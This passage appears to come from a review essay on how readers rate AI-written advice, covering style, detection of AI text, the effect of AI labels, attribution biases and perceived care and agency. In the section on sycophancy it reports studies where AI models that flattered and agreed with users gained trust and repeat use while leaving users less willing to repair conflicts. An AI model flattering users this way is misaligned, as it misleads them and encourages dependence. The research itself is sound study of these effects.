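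A later experiment suggests that style has less influence on whether people agree with a moral argument. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected short justifications from 30 people and two 2022 GPT-3.5 models for choices in 60 scenarios, some of them moral dilemmas. New participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each justification, and said whether they agreed with it and with the choice it defended. A justification's length, typing errors and use of "I" all affected these guesses, but none of the three predicted whether participants agreed.

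The content of the justifications seems to have mattered more. Participants tended to disagree with those that used words such as "save" and "lives", which often came up in arguments for sacrificing one person to help several. They tended to agree with those that used the word "murder", often in statements that killing innocent people is always wrong.

Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's justifications to make them shorter and add typing errors. Before the rewriting, participants had leaned towards the AI's justifications over the human ones in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Afterwards they no longer did. The researchers think this probably means that language quality affects how acceptable a judgement seems. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the older model's lead was not statistically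 significant even before the rewriting, and the rewriting may have changed the arguments as well as the style.

The study does not settle whether style inflates ratings of advice. People can admire how well someone argues for pushing the man off the bridge and still disagree. People rating advice about sleep are less likely to have a firm opinion of their own, so style could influence them more.

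### Guessing who wrote it

Readers also guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text by judging which kind of writing it resembles more. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied this with models that predate ChatGPT. In six experiments, 4,600 people read online job, dating and holiday rental profiles and said which ones an AI had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Paying people for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback made almost no difference.

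The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so they were not guessing at random. The researchers therefore compared the features that made readers suspect an AI with the features that AI profiles really had, as in the lens model.

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers thought it was AI | Change in the odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
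| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |

Readers gave too little weight to repetition and associated grammatical mistakes with the wrong kind of writer. They also took mentions of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, although neither was significantly more common in human profiles. The text contained useful clues, since a simple rule that flagged profiles other people had found nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time.

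Jakesch and colleagues then used these mistakes to fool new readers by selecting AI profiles with the features people associated with humans. The readers judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles that humans had written. The selected profiles only had to match what readers expected a human to write, so they did not have to come from a more capable model.

Newer studies have mostly found that people are still poor at recognising AI content. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) concludes that people on average do not reliably beat chance, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices. Shulman and colleagues found little evidence that people could tell whether a person or an AI had written health advice on diabetes and back pain. Neither training nor personal experience of the condition had an effect.

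Accuracy is higher for some readers and some comparisons. Garcia and colleagues' participants were right 64% of the time about the older model and 71% about the newer one, whose writing was more repetitive and pedantic. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that people who use language models for writing every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to specific clues in the text. Familiarity with AI writing may therefore help more than knowledge of the subject.

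People can keep relying on a clue after it has stopped working. In Garcia and colleagues' rewritten texts, typing errors were about as common in the AI's justifications as in the human ones, but participants still took them as a sign of a human writer, though less than before. Polish is an especially unreliable clue because readers interpret it in opposite ways. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that people can take fluency and good grammar as signs of either a human or a machine, and that a personal voice can lead them to mistake AI text for human writing.

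In a blind rating of Ruth's two replies, one rater may therefore take the model's headings as a sign that a careful professional wrote the reply, while another takes them as a sign that a chatbot did. The headings can then affect the score both directly and by changing who the rater thinks wrote the reply.

### When presentation deserves credit

Raters are sometimes right to reward good presentation. Headings can make advice easier to use, and a kind first line might make Ruth more willing to try it. Completeness is partly a matter of substance, since an extra suggestion gives her something else to do. Shulman and colleagues describe a study by Van Bulck and Moons in which experts judged ChatGPT's health advice to be trustworthy and potentially valuable to patients, partly because it was easy to understand. Some also criticised it for leaving out information, so they did not simply mistake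 clarity for completeness.

Relying on resemblance can also be sensible, as Kahneman and Tversky accepted. Shulman and colleagues cite a review by Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, which found that simple rules of thumb can outperform complex statistical models in the right setting. The cue must still be informative there, as polish was for the human answers in the worked example.

Even then, judging answers by their polish was unfair to some writers. In the example, 20 of the 100 good human answers were plain, and a rater who relied on polish would have undervalued them. Some of those answers might have come from experts writing in a second language. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* suggests that cheap writing help may reduce the disadvantage of job and other applicants who have less money or whose first language is not English. Readers lose a convenient signal, but polish partly reflected schooling and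 fluency in English, which have little to do with whether someone knows how to treat insomnia.

Steyvers and colleagues found that one feature of presentation, how sure the model sounded, could help readers judge its answers. Besides length, they varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and readers' confidence followed it closely. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. They did not choose more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little to improve on the model's choice. But someone who knows that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask a person who knows more.

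Wording and length both changed how much people trusted an answer, but only the matched wording gave them a good reason to change their trust. Similarly, a rater should usually ignore headings when judging whether the model's advice to Ruth is correct, but should consider them when judging whether she is likely to follow it.

Raters asked about overall quality must each decide whether headings should count. Asking about each kind of quality separately is better but may not be enough, since Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency even when they had separate criteria for them.

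## How does the name on the advice change the rating?

People were discounting machines' judgements long before language models could write advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied forecasters who had to choose between a person's predictions and a statistical algorithm's. Such algorithms usually predict more accurately than people do, yet the forecasters often chose the person. They were especially reluctant to use the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. When the two made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Logg and colleagues (2019) named the opposite pattern algorithm appreciation.

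Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" for almost any tendency to give machine advice less weight, including in cases quite unlike the original study. Forecasters in that study had seen the algorithm make errors, and anyone could check afterwards whose predictions were better. Ruth's raters would see one reply about sleep with a name on it. If they rate it lower because it came from a language model, they are relying on what they already believe about such models, and they won't see a later result that could correct them.

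The average discount is small. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades, found an average consumer response to AI of d = −0.21. Consumers responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, such as robots, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business.

### One set of answers, three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) measured how much lower people rate medical advice when they believe an AI was involved. The study used four short exchanges in which a patient asks a health platform about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. GPT-3.5 drafted the answers, and a physician edited them, added information and checked their accuracy. All 1,050 participants read the same exchanges. The researchers told a third of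 them that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together, which was the truth.

Participants found the answers less empathetic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) under the AI label than under the physician label. Osborne and Bailey found a difference of about the same size in ratings of the quality of relationship advice. Labelling the answers as coming from both an AI and a physician lowered the ratings as much as the AI label did. But participants found the answers equally easy to understand under all three labels.

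The second experiment, with 1,230 people chosen to resemble the UK population, gave the same results. Participants also rated how willing they would be to follow the advice, and they were less willing when they thought an AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). When offered a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the physician group saved it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may be curious about a medical chatbot without being willing to follow its advice.

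Reis and colleagues excluded the 9% of people in this second experiment who could not correctly say which source they had been given. The results therefore apply to readers who noticed the label. The average effect is probably smaller on a real website, where many people would overlook it.

### Before and after reading the advice

The blind comparison between GPT-4 and Kwame Anthony Appiah, described earlier, was a pilot. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people five dilemmas each from the same set of twenty. The first group saw no advice. They imagined they had written in with the dilemma and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers with truthful labels and chose GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers without labels and chose GPT-4's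 in 53.7%.

The first group chose an adviser, while the others said which of two texts would be more useful to the reader, so the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may not mean that people warmed to AI once they had seen how good its advice is. People can find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person, as most of the raters in Howe and colleagues' surveys did. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat only the comparison between the second and third groups as a clean test.

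In that comparison, GPT-4 did 6.9 percentage points worse with labels than without them. Because of a programming error, the planned attention checks never appeared, which may have added noise and made the effect look smaller than it was. Usefulness ratings moved in the same direction. On a seven-point scale, people rated Appiah's answers 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's with labels and 0.11 points lower without them, though the 0.11-point gap could be due to chance.

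The article's abstract describes these results as a fall in algorithm aversion from 72.6% to 53.2% and then to 46.3%. It counts every choice of the human as aversion, but people in the third group did not know which answer was the human's, so those who preferred Appiah's were not avoiding an algorithm. Only the 6.9-point gap between the last two figures can be attributed to the labels.

On four of the twenty dilemmas, people who had read both answers chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move beach gear someone had left unattended. Appiah told the letter-writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract.

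### A lead large enough to survive the label

GPT-4 did better in a test of sympathy. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies to each. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online writers in the second experiment, and from five volunteers who answer calls for a Toronto crisis line in the third. Some raters saw truthful labels showing the source of each reply, and others saw no labels.

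These replies offered support more than advice, but the design is similar enough to Meincke and colleagues' to compare how often raters in the two studies preferred GPT-4's text.

| Human writers | GPT-4 preferred, no labels | GPT-4 preferred, truthful labels | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ethicist | 53.7% | 46.8% | Meincke and colleagues |
| Selected online writers | 68% | 57% | Ovsyannikova and colleagues |
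| Crisis line volunteers | 74% | 62% | Ovsyannikova and colleagues |

The labels lowered GPT-4's score by 7 to 12 percentage points each time. Whether it stayed ahead depended largely on the size of its lead without them. It lost its narrow lead over Appiah but kept its large lead over the crisis line volunteers.

Ratings of compassion fell more sharply. On a five-point scale, visible labels cut GPT-4's lead by more than half, from 0.65 to 0.27 points over the selected writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 over the volunteers. But the raters were bystanders, and someone who had just lost a parent might care much more about whether a person had written the reply.

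Because truthful labels name both writers, these experiments cannot separate a penalty for the AI from a bonus for the human. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, which studied persuasive writing, supports the bonus explanation. Knowing that AI had been involved did not lower people's ratings of a text, and the bias instead raised ratings of human work. The distinction makes no practical difference when a reader is choosing between two replies. It matters more when there is only one, because an AI label would do little harm by itself if this explanation is right.

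### Cases with little or no discount

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels change how persuasive a message is. They had GPT-4o write messages about four policies, such as paying college athletes, and showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label for comparison. On average, reading a message moved people's support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100.

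The AI label made almost no difference. Messages with the label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those credited to a human expert and 0.11 points more persuasive than those with no label, but both differences could be due to chance. Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly either, although almost everyone in the AI group believed the label.

The AI label could still slightly reduce the messages' effect. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with a human expert runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, and a loss of 2.89 would be nearly a third of the messages' total effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people responded significantly worse to the AI label than to the human one.

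Two features of the experiment may also have limited the penalty for the AI label. The label was flattering. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes it as crediting the messages to an expert model trained in US policy. The messages also relied on evidence and logic, which Gallegos and colleagues think may persuade people regardless of the author. They expect a larger penalty for AI messages that try to sound personal. The model's sympathetic first line to Ruth is closer to that kind of message.

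Other experiments on persuasion had conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but this didn't change how they rated the advice's quality or whether they intended to use it.

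In sport, an AI label may even help. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, asked 273 people to estimate a team's chances in matches at the 2024 Olympics. For many of the matches, they showed a probability labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The researchers had calculated all of these probabilities from betting odds and then shifted them up or down. The high and low versions were about 15 percentage points apart, and people's estimates differed by 4.75 points depending on which they saw. The AI's numbers seemed to influence estimates slightly more than the expert's, but the difference was not significant. People were also more confident in their estimates after seeing an AI's number, by 0.10 points on a six-point scale.

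That increase in confidence is statistically reliable, but it came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29 points. It was 0.02 in football and slightly negative in handball. Participants also saw only a percentage, with no reasoning or tone to judge. The experiment is good evidence that people don't always discount a machine's advice, but weak evidence that an AI label would help a written reply.

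The nurse experiment mentioned earlier, from Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg's *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, did find that people rated advice lower when it was attributed to AI. Its 1,502 participants read either expected or surprising advice. For lowering cholesterol, for instance, the expected advice was to eat less saturated fat, and the surprising advice was to cut carbohydrates but keep eating full-fat dairy.

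The source and the intuitiveness of the advice affected credibility about equally, each explaining around 3% of the variation in ratings. But when participants said whether the patient should take the advice, intuitiveness explained about 5% of the variation and the source only about 1%. Surprising advice lost the most credibility when it concerned chest pain, where the stakes were highest. Participants rated AI advice lower than a nurse's by about the same amount whether the advice was expected or surprising.

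### Judging advice and taking it

The disagreement may depend partly on whether people are judging advice for someone else or deciding what to do themselves. In their meta-analysis *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* (Journal of Public Policy & Marketing, special issue *Generative AI*), Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman found that people who had to decide whether to accept a recommendation generally preferred human advice. Bystanders who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. The preference for humans also weakened when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. People rate health plans just as highly when an AI wrote them but are less likely to adopt them, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*.

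This fits the sports result, since nobody had a stake in a hockey match in a questionnaire. It also fits an experiment on strongly held beliefs. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it over three rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this convincing.

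Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 under the AI label and about 13 under the human labels, a difference of 5.88 points (d = 0.30). The supposed humans had no medical expertise, so people were not deferring to a doctor. Ballot and colleagues had predicted a larger fall under the AI label because they expected an AI to seem neutral and less threatening to argue with.

Ballot and colleagues may have overestimated the label's effect. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained in the group told they had a human partner may have been easier to persuade. They also had the model write in a human, less polite style under both labels, which could have put off people who expected a chatbot. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues used nearly the same method on conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no difference.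 Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health is more personal and because people may have grown warier of chatbots between the two studies.

The distinction between bystanders and decision-makers does not explain every result. Participants in Reis and colleagues' experiments were bystanders judging answers to somebody else's questions, and they still rated the AI lower. Participants in the nurse experiment were also bystanders, and the source affected how credible they found the advice more than whether they thought the patient should take it, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

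Another possible explanation for the lack of preference among bystanders is that two effects cancelled out. If some of them compared texts that really came from different authors, the AI's text may have been better, while its label lowered its rating. People who discounted AI would then appear to have no preference.

### Why people mark AI down

People may discount AI advice because they expect AI to be less competent. In the nurse experiment, participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6 out of 7 and the "AI nurse" at 4.82 (d = 0.58). ChatGPT scored 4.88, so describing the AI as trained for healthcare made no difference. Expected competence could also explain why the discount disappears for match predictions, where an AI with a lot of data might seem at least as good as an expert. Wunderlich and colleagues describe a similar theory by Qin and colleagues, which holds that people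 prefer an algorithm only when they think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment.

Ruth might well want personal treatment. Reis and colleagues mention a possible cause of their results, "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI will not take someone's individual circumstances into account, but they did not test this explanation.

People may also want an adviser who has been through the same thing. This explanation has the least evidence, because none of these experiments varied the supposed author's experience. The closest result is Osborne and Bailey's finding that the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of authenticity more than ratings of quality. Readers may have missed a person's experience behind the words, but the result could equally reflect a sense that machines are not sincere. A better test would attribute the same sleep advice to a person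 who had suffered from insomnia, a person who had not, and an AI. If lived experience explains the preference, advice attributed to the person who had not suffered from insomnia should lose much of its advantage over the AI's.

A related explanation is that people rate AI advice lower because they think nobody behind it cares or has made an effort. Participants in the nurse experiment thought the AI sources less benevolent, and Reis and colleagues' participants found the AI-labelled answers less empathetic. But in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' fourth experiment, where every reply was truthfully labelled, raters still found GPT-4's replies more caring than the crisis line volunteers' (3.24 to 2.69 out of 5). They were rating how much care the replies expressed, which people can apparently recognise without believing that the author feels anything. None of these experiments tested the effect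 of effort by telling people how long a reply had taken to write.

People who see an AI label with no explanation seem to assume that no human was involved. The best direct test of this is Altay and Gilardi's (2024) *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Its first experiment found that an AI label lowered people's willingness to believe and share news headlines by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying the headline was false. The second experiment, with about 3,000 people, explained to some participants what the label meant. The label had no significant effect when participants were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no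 explanation.

This finding is hard to reconcile with Reis and colleagues' joint label, which told people that a physician had been involved but still lowered ratings as much as the AI label did. The tasks may explain the difference, since a reader might not mind AI drafting a news story but object to it having any part in a diagnosis. The comparisons also differed. Altay and Gilardi compared labelled headlines with unlabelled ones, while Reis and colleagues compared the joint label with one naming a physician alone. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people had more trust in a human and an AI working together when assured that the human would make the decisions. The joint label may not have made that clear.

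Ballot and colleagues found signs of another cause, a suspicion that the AI was not neutral. Participants saw the AI-labelled partner as less neutral than the supposedly human one, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. But the researchers measured perceived neutrality after the conversation, so participants may have rated the AI as biased because it had failed to convince them.

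### When the source is evidence

Readers who cannot check advice usually have some reason to consider how the adviser is described, and people do respond to such descriptions. Researchers measure this response as weight on advice, which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 datasets and finds that people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's answer when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

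The harder question is how much weight the source deserves. A standard way to combine an uncertain impression with background knowledge is to take a weighted average:

**best estimate = w × quality judged from the text + (1 − w) × average quality of that source**

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for readers who judge the text better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors' replies about sleep deserve 8 out of 10 on average and a language model's deserve 7. One of Ruth's raters reads a reply and thinks it deserves 7, but knows little about insomnia, so w is 0.5. If a doctor wrote the reply, the best estimate is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5. If the model wrote it, the best estimate is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7. The rater should score the model's reply half a point lower, even though the words are the same.

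If a rater takes off a whole point when the model's record justifies only half, the extra half point is bias. A sleep clinician with a w of 0.9 should take off only a tenth of a point, because the clinician can see most of what matters in the text. If the model's replies were as good as the doctors' on average, nobody should take off anything. If they were better, a rater who ignored the label would undervalue the model.

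Most label experiments measure how much people lower their ratings when advice is labelled as AI, without establishing how much they should. Reis and colleagues call their result a bias, but a reader who had seen chatbots make medical errors could defend rating AI-labelled answers about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. People who saw the AI label had no way of knowing that the physician had checked these answers, so their lower ratings could be reasonable given what they knew and still be wrong for these answers.

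People's ratings of advice with the joint label are harder to defend. If they had marked the AI down because they expected errors, a physician's involvement should have reassured them at least a little, but it made no difference to their ratings of reliability. Expecting errors would explain this only if they also believed that doctors approve whatever the AI writes.

Altay and Gilardi's results also suggest a bias. Half of the headlines written by journalists and half of those written by GPT-3.5 were true, so the AI label gave no information about accuracy. It lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, making readers more sceptical but no better at spotting false headlines. The label might still be useful outside the experiment, if websites that publish AI-written news are careless about facts.

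How much weight raters should give the author's name also depends on the question. The name should not affect their judgement of whether a reply contains kind words, but it may be the best evidence available of whether anyone felt sorry for Ruth. Ovsyannikova and colleagues accept that people who discount an AI's sympathy may be showing legitimate scepticism. When a survey asks only how "empathetic" a reply is, some raters will judge the words and others the author's feelings, so the researchers cannot tell whether a lower score for a reply labelled as AI is a mistake.

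Even a discount that was once reasonable can go out of date. The label "AI" covers both GPT-3.5, which drafted the medical answers in Reis and colleagues' experiments, and models several generations newer. A rater who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 may still judge all of them by GPT-3.5's record. People can also overrate AI. In the nurse experiment, participants who distrusted conventional medicine thought the AI nurse was more competent than other participants did, although they had no more information about its accuracy.

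## Do readers infer character and understanding from the text?

Readers form an impression of an author even when nobody tells them who it is. Aharoni and colleagues' raters saw only short, unlabelled passages, yet they tended to think that whoever wrote GPT-4's passages was a better person than whoever wrote the student's. Ruth might similarly infer from the seven suggestions in the model's reply that the author knows about sleep, and from the kind first line that the author cares about her. She might also feel that the author understands what she is going through.

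Readers may infer competence, benevolence and a mind from the text, and any of these inferences can be right while the others are wrong. Correspondence bias, the tendency to mistake the effect of a situation for a lasting trait, could distort all of them, though the classic experiments on it involved only people judging other people.

### An essay written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 American students an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. The exam question, printed before the essay, told the writer to defend Castro, to criticise him, or to choose a side. The readers predicted how the writer would really respond to ten statements about Cuba, which gave an estimate of his attitude from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

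When the writer had chosen his side, readers put his attitude at 59.6 if he defended Castro and 17.4 if he criticised him, a gap of 42.2 points. When readers knew that the essay question had dictated his side, the essay should have revealed little about his opinion. They still gave estimates of 44.1 and 22.9, a gap of 21.2 points, about half as large.

Some readers might have overlooked the instruction or doubted it, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students. This time the text was a speech for a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe, and a team adviser had assigned the side. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech understood that the writer had little choice, rating the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. But the gap again fell only by half, from 34.8 points to 17.6. Some readers had to write an assigned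 speech of their own first, which made no systematic difference. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a page of course notes, describes the effect as replicated for more than 30 years.

The third experiment used recorded speeches for and against racial segregation. The speaker was given a list of arguments to use. Listeners still inferred his attitude from an assigned speech, and they extended the inference to subjects he had not mentioned, such as whether unions should be free to organise workers. Ruth might similarly infer from one kind sentence that the model would be honest with her.

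A model can also write a kind sentence because its developers told it to, in standing instructions that users do not see. Jones and Harris's readers, by contrast, could read the exam question. If people who know about an instruction correct for only about half of its effect, people who have never seen it are unlikely to correct for it at all.

It is less clear how big a mistake the readers made. The assigned writers still chose their arguments and wording, and a student who can readily write a defence of Castro may be a little more sympathetic to him than one who struggles. Jones and Harris expected the effect to disappear if someone merely read out another person's speech. They concluded that readers gave the text more weight than a rational analysis would, but they had no figure for the right weight.

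### The questioner's advantage

In the other classic experiment, reported in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, 1977), one participant wrote difficult general knowledge questions and another tried to answer them. The researchers assigned the roles at random. The questioners could pick subjects they knew about, and nobody tested them on anything else.

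In a quiz study by Ross and colleagues, contestants correctly answered only four out of ten of the questions that questioners had picked, according to 1Cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*, a set of psychology study notes. Both the contestants and the people watching then rated the questioners' general knowledge above the contestants'. The questioners, who knew how they had picked their questions, did not rate themselves higher. Ross and colleagues concluded that people had not allowed enough for the advantage of being the questioner.

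Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, replicated the quiz effect in Australia but suggested that contestants might be following a norm of modesty. That could explain why contestants praised the questioners, but it poorly explains the observers' ratings, since observers had no need to be modest. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, argue that the observers' judgements are reasonable. An observer who watches someone miss six questions learns something about that person, but cannot see what the questioner would have missed.

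Although a language model answers questions rather than setting them, it has the questioner's advantage because it largely determines which facts appear. Ruth sees the seven suggestions in its reply, but she can't tell from the reply whether it left out the one a sleep clinician would have started with. Her colleague's two sentences show far less knowledge, even if the colleague could have talked for an hour.

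If Ruth concludes that the model is better informed about sleep than the colleague, she may well be right. But she would be wrong to treat the reply as a fair sample of the model's knowledge. A fair sample would include questions that somebody else had picked, with answers she could check.

### Looking confident

People also judge competence by how confident someone seems. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched a supposed person and a supposed robot decide which of two speckled squares contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The same statistical rules generated both agents' choices and response times.

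Participants judged quick choices to be more confident than slow ones, and correct choices to be more confident when the pattern was easier to see. Speed and ease are sensible clues to how sure a person is. But participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person (54.2 compared with 45.7), although the two behaved identically. They rated the robot as more competent (d = 0.70) and somewhat more trustworthy (d = 0.33).

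The robot's advantage persisted when the researchers removed its picture and described the robot as a computer algorithm. The advantage was smaller, at 63.2 to 59.1, when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. In another experiment, participants were more likely to change their answer when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did. When the task was to recognise emotions in faces, however, participants saw no overall difference between human and machine in confidence, competence or trustworthiness.

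In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one that had started out better as more confident, by 3.75 points. People apparently see confidence in machines partly because they expect machines to be accurate.

These were simple choices, so the results may not carry over to written advice. Ruth's question also has a factual side, which people expect machines to handle well, and an emotional side, which they may not. If speed influences readers of advice, it will often mislead them, because models also write wrong answers quickly.

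PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* describes research in which people favoured a slow reasoner over an intuitive one on complex problems, even when they had only a few seconds to decide. A quick solution to a hard problem can look careless, even though a quick choice between two squares looks confident. A model that visibly pauses before answering might therefore seem thorough, but the pause would be as unreliable a clue as speed unless it improves the answer.

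### Reading care into a reply

Terache, Demoulin and Yzerbyt note in *Warmth and Competence in Interpersonal Comparisons* that social groups stereotyped as higher in warmth are often seen as lower in competence, and vice versa. But with AI advice, the same feature of a reply can make the AI seem both warmer and more competent.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports experiments on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The model either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing model rated its responses about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale. Their trust in its ability (performance trust) and their trust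 in its integrity (moral trust) were each a little under half a point higher. They were also more inclined to use it again.

Those who talked to the endorsing model also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only echoed their views. They seem to have taken agreement to mean that someone impartial had considered their case.

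A friendly tone seems to matter less than agreement. In another of the experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where an online community had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community, in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style by itself had no significant effect on rated quality or either kind of trust. Siding with the reader raised all three, though moral trust rose less when the style was warm. So the kind opening of the model's reply to Ruth might raise its ratings more if it also told her she had been handling the problem well.

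Another 801 people read the neutral replies and were told, truthfully or not, that a person or an AI had written them. This makes it possible to compare the effect of flattery with that of a human label.

| Judgement, on a seven-point scale | Points gained by taking the reader's side | Points gained by a human label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the author's ability | 0.68 | 0.56 |
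| Trust in the author's integrity | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| Likelihood of asking again | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The label affected integrity ratings most, consistent with the lower empathy ratings that AI labels produced in other experiments. But flattery made readers more certain that they were in the right by about the same amount whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because readers often took the ones they tried as mild approval. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from readers marking down criticism rather than rewarding flattery. Either way, the imagined dilemmas are fairly good evidence that readers made a mistake, since they gave higher scores to replies that contradicted most people's view of the case.

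People may even infer that an adviser cares about them from how well things turn out. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, analysed a game in which a simulated robot, not a language model, advised players whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot's sequence of right and wrong recommendations was fixed in advance, so results differed among players with the same version only because of their choices to follow or ignore the advice.

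In the first of two datasets, with 199 players, those who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, agreeing more with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." A player who was right ten percentage points more often rated its benevolence about 0.3 points higher out of seven, after the researchers allowed for the version of the robot and how often the player obeyed it. This is a correlation, and better players might differ in other ways. But if the same thing happens with written advice, Ruth could come to think the model more caring because her sleep happened to improve.

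### From a helpful reply to a mind

Ruth might also infer that the model has intentions or feelings. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, who read about moral dilemmas and imagined asking a language model for advice. The researchers measured perceived agency (the impression that a system acts independently and intentionally) separately from perceived morality (the impression that it can tell right from wrong).

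People who saw the model as more human-like or more alive also attributed more agency to it, and those who attributed more agency thought it more morally capable. People who found it more likeable or intelligent also thought it more moral, but they did not attribute significantly more agency to it. People may therefore trust a pleasant, clever adviser on moral questions without thinking it has intentions of its own.

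The survey cannot show what causes what, since people who already think models have intentions may find them more human-like as a result. Participants also imagined the advice, so their answers may reflect their general opinion of chatbots more than anything in a text. Liew and colleagues left out perceived feelings.

Other surveys have asked about subjective experience directly. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites two in which most participants said ChatGPT was conscious. Peters notes that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is. But people can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it, and Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could explain the statement. Some people give the answer they think a survey expects, some show loyalty to an online community, and some play along as they would with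 a cartoon character. Others do believe it, and in a few cases the belief may be a delusion.

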